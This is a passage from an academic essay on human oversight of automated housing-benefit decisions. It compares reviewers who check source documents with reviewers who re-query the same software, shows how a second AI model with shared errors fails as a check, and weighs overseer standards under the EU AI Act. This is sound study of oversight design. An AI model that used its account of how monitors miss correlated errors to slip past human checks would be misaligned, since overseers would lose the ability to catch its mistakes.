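In earlier work, Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. According to Sterz and colleagues, he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they often rely on human discretion to keep automated decisions in check. But there is little evidence that people can reliably do this. A rule that assumes they can may protect nobody, while making a flawed system look acceptable because a person signs off its decisions. Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them as a safeguard.

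Studies of automation bias support his doubts about people's abilities. Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have sometimes caught a system's errors, and that researchers are finding better ways to combine people and machines. In one design, the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes through automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people restricted in this way decided more accurately with the system, but they couldn't choose the right answer when the set left it out.

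These successes show that oversight can work, but not that it works in Marta's office. Green still seems right to demand evidence, and Sterz and colleagues' conditions help identify what it should cover. If Marta misses errors because she has 30 seconds for each claim, more training won't help much.

Another reply is that oversight rules can give people authority they would otherwise lack. Without such a rule, Marta's manager might tell her to approve everything the software produces. This benefit depends on her knowing when to use that authority. If she doesn't, her signature may reassure the public without improving the decisions.

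### A thousand decisions and two reviewers

If software is part of an overseer's thinking, she may know more than she would without it but also be worse at checking that software.

Suppose the housing-benefit software decides 1,000 claims a month and gets 100 of them wrong. Marta checks its decisions against each claimant's documents and catches 70 of the errors. Her colleague Piotr checks them by asking the same software whether each decision was right. He catches only the 10 errors for which the software gives a different answer when he asks again.

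| Who checks | Errors caught | Errors left in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 (10%) |
| Piotr, asking the same software | 10 | 90 (9%) |
| Marta, reading the documents | 70 | 30 (3%) |

This assumes that neither reviewer changes any correct decisions. If Marta wrongly changed 5% of the 900 correct ones, she would add 45 errors and leave 75 in total. If she wrongly changed more than about 7.8% (70/900), she would add more errors than she fixed.

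Piotr might still know more about housing benefit than Marta does while he has the software. It gives him instant access to every rule and past decision, and if he has used it for years, it may be part of how he thinks about claims. For the kinds of claim it nearly always gets right, the epistemic parity principle may support saying that he knows the correct decision. Marta might get 200 claims wrong if she decided all 1,000 without the software, but she is the better check because she makes different mistakes from the software and looks again when she and the software disagree.

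The difference between them doesn't depend on whether the extended mind is real. If the software is only a tool, Piotr still catches 10 errors, because he is using one source twice. But if the software is part of his mind, he is checking his own work, which is awkward for an employer who wants to count his review as a safeguard.

A comparison with knowledge held in the head supports this. An accountant who adds up a column again may catch a slip, but if she has misunderstood a tax rule, she will apply it wrongly both times. Companies therefore have somebody else audit her accounts, however much she knows. Treating Piotr's software like his own memory is a reason to have somebody else check his work too. He can't vouch for the software by consulting it, any more than Otto could vouch for his notebook by rereading it.

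This doesn't mean overseers should avoid extended cognition altogether. Marta could rely on a notebook of benefit rules as completely as Otto relies on his notebook without becoming a worse check on the software, unless she had copied the rules from the software's explanations.

### Asking a second model

Piotr could ask a different AI model instead. Marinov argues that this can reveal problems but can't establish which answer is true. Different models may make the same mistakes because they were trained on overlapping texts, and when they disagree, their answers don't show which one is correct. Marinov recommends asking each model without showing it the other's answer or the user's opinion, and using a reliable outside source to settle factual questions.

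A second model helps more when it shares fewer errors with the first. Suppose the second model also gets 100 of the 1,000 claims wrong. Since each claim can only be approved or refused, the models give the same answer whenever both are wrong.

| Relationship between the models' errors | Both wrong | First model's errors that disagreement reveals | Correct decisions that the second model disputes |
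|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically independent | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 60 in common | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 90 in common | 90 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, asking the second model is no better than asking the first one again. Even in the best case, half of the 180 disagreements concern decisions that were right, so somebody still has to read the documents.

If Marta read only those 180 files and again found 70% of the errors in them, she would catch 63 and leave 37. That is nearly as good as reading all 1,000 files, with less than a fifth of the work. But if the models shared 60 errors, she would read 80 files, catch 28 errors and leave 72. Marinov proposes a method but doesn't measure how often current models share errors, so the office would have to test both models on old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, and repeat the test when either model changed.

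The same point applies to the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric identification. If each reviewer independently catches 70 of 100 false matches, 9 get past both on average. If both struggle with the same blurred photographs, as many as 30 could.

### Three standards for an overseer

We could require Marta to know the right decision in each case, to know how reliable the software is on that kind of case, or to be able to detect when it fails. She would need different support from her employer and the software supplier to meet each standard.

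| Standard | Records | Version notices | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the right decision | The claimant's original documents and the rules in force at the time | Of little use, if she works out the answer without the software | An expert decides a sample of the same claims without seeing her answers |
| Knowing how reliable the software is on such cases | Error rates for each kind of claim and each version | Advance notice of which kinds of claim an update may affect | Old claims with known outcomes, run again after every update |
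| Being able to detect failure | Logs of inputs, outputs and corrections, and the results of appeals | A reason to look harder, but not the only alarm | Thorough checks of a random sample, and planted errors |

Knowing the right decision is the most demanding standard if Marta has to reach it independently, because she must then do nearly all the work the software was supposed to save. This is reasonable for a dismissal, which is rare and can ruin someone's life, and California's corroboration rule comes closest to requiring it. Letting her meet the standard by trusting the software would make it much easier but defeat the purpose of oversight. She might know the right answer in many of the 900 cases where nobody needed to step in, but she would be wrong in the other 100, where someone did.

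Knowing how reliable the software is helps Marta decide which files to read. Suppose it gets 2% of 800 ordinary claims wrong and 42% of 200 claims from self-employed people. That makes 16 errors and 84 errors, for a total of 100. If Marta reads only the self-employed claimants' files and catches 70% of the errors in them, she finds about 59 errors and misses about 41, after reading a fifth of the files. She couldn't have known to choose those files from the overall error rate of 10%. Testing the software on 100 self-employed claims would be enough to show the problem, since it would estimate the 42% error rate to within about 10 percentage points.

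Error rates are useful only while they are current. An overseer who knows last year's rates may be worse off than one who knows she has no rates, because the first may stop checking the tool's ordinary claims just as an update starts to make them less accurate.

She therefore also needs to be able to detect failure, as epistemic integration requires. She could thoroughly check 50 random decisions every month. At an error rate of 10%, she should find about five errors. If she raises the alarm whenever she finds ten or more, the chance of a false alarm in any month is only about 2%. If the error rate jumps to 30%, she has about a 96% chance of noticing within a month. But if it rises only to 15%, her chance is about 21%, so a small increase could go unnoticed for several months. These figures assume that a thorough check finds every error, which Marta's ordinary reading does not.

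Appeals can also reveal failures, though people rarely appeal when they receive money they weren't entitled to. The office would also need to keep the software's logs long enough to cover appeals. If appeals took eight months, the AI Act's six-month minimum would be too short, although Article 26 also requires the period to suit the system's purpose.

Article 14 mostly requires overseers to know how reliable the software is and to be able to detect when it fails. It does not require them to know the right answer in every case. That seems sensible for a system that makes thousands of decisions, if someone with access to the original documents checks enough of those decisions to find out how many are wrong.

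### What an organisation knows

An office can hold information that its overseer never sees. Suppose its database contains hundreds of appeal rulings which together show that the software mishandles claims from self-employed people, but nobody has told Marta, the overseer. We may want to say that the office knew about the problem even though no employee had noticed the pattern.

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, applies the idea of extended cognition to companies and proposes a way to measure what they know. He treats a company's knowledge as its capacity to find something out quickly and reliably. Each method of finding it out gets a score:

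s = (1 − e) / (1 + T/τ)

Here T is the expected time the method takes, τ is a reference time that depends on the context, and e is the total error rate. The company knows the fact if its best method scores above a threshold, which can be higher when more is at stake. To calculate e, Perrier combines the error rates for finding the information (r), generating an answer from it (g) and verifying the answer (v):

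e = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − g)(1 − v)

If these rates are 5%, 4% and 2%, the total error rate is about 10.6%. If the search takes six minutes and the reference time is an hour, the score is about 0.81. The office then knows about the problem if the threshold is 0.8, but not if it is 0.9.

Under the formula, an archive search that takes an hour and is never wrong scores 0.5, while a chatbot that answers in a second and is wrong 40% of the time scores almost 0.6. Speed matters when we ask what a company could reasonably have found out, but the company doesn't know an answer better because it came quickly. The formula also counts any verification step that has errors of its own as raising the total error rate, when a good check should lower that rate by catching earlier mistakes. Finally, the formula assumes that errors at each step are independent, which they wouldn't be if the same model wrote and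 checked the answer. Perrier recognises this last problem and recommends measuring the combined error rate in such cases.

A more basic difficulty is that being able to find something out is different from already knowing it, as Telo's phone book showed. Perrier's measure fits better with legal rules about what a company ought to have known. As he points out, directors who could have discovered a fact in milliseconds have a weaker excuse for ignorance than directors who would have needed archivists to search for months. Deliberately avoiding a quick search could also be evidence of wilful blindness. Neither judgement requires that the company knew the fact all along.

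### Responsibility for AI-assisted decisions

Whether Marta or Piotr deserves blame for a wrong decision depends partly on what each could have known and done. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. People can be wrong about their own responsibility, but the result suggests that more information may not make overseers feel responsible if they can't act on it.

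In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) ask how AI could change whether someone is a moral agent. They hold that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, to deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and to be motivated and able to act on her conclusion. In one imagined case, a severe personality disorder prevents Mari from choosing freely until a smart shirt improves her impulse control enough that she can. In another, Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD, disturbs and bullies his teammates when he is anxious, but behaves much better once a smartwatch warns him of coming anxiety attacks. He meant well even before he had the watch, so it is unclear whether he now deserves more credit for behaving well more often or less because it takes him less effort.

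A device that detected when Marta's attention was slipping could similarly help her meet the self-control condition for effective oversight. If she needed the device to do her job and her employer took it away, the employer would share responsibility for the errors she then missed.

Telakivi and colleagues also use Hernández-Orallo and Vold's distinction between a person extended by a tool and a group of agents working together. A tool that extends a person isn't autonomous, so using it isn't collaboration. If the software extends Piotr, he can't share the blame with it as he could with a colleague. But he may still have an excuse, because people aren't fully to blame for mistakes they had no reasonable way to avoid.

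Suppose Piotr approves a wrong refusal of a self-employed woman's claim, and she loses her home. If the office had the error rates for such claims and never gave them to him, only he has a good excuse. If he had read the figures and had time to open the file, but asked the software again instead, he shares responsibility with the office.
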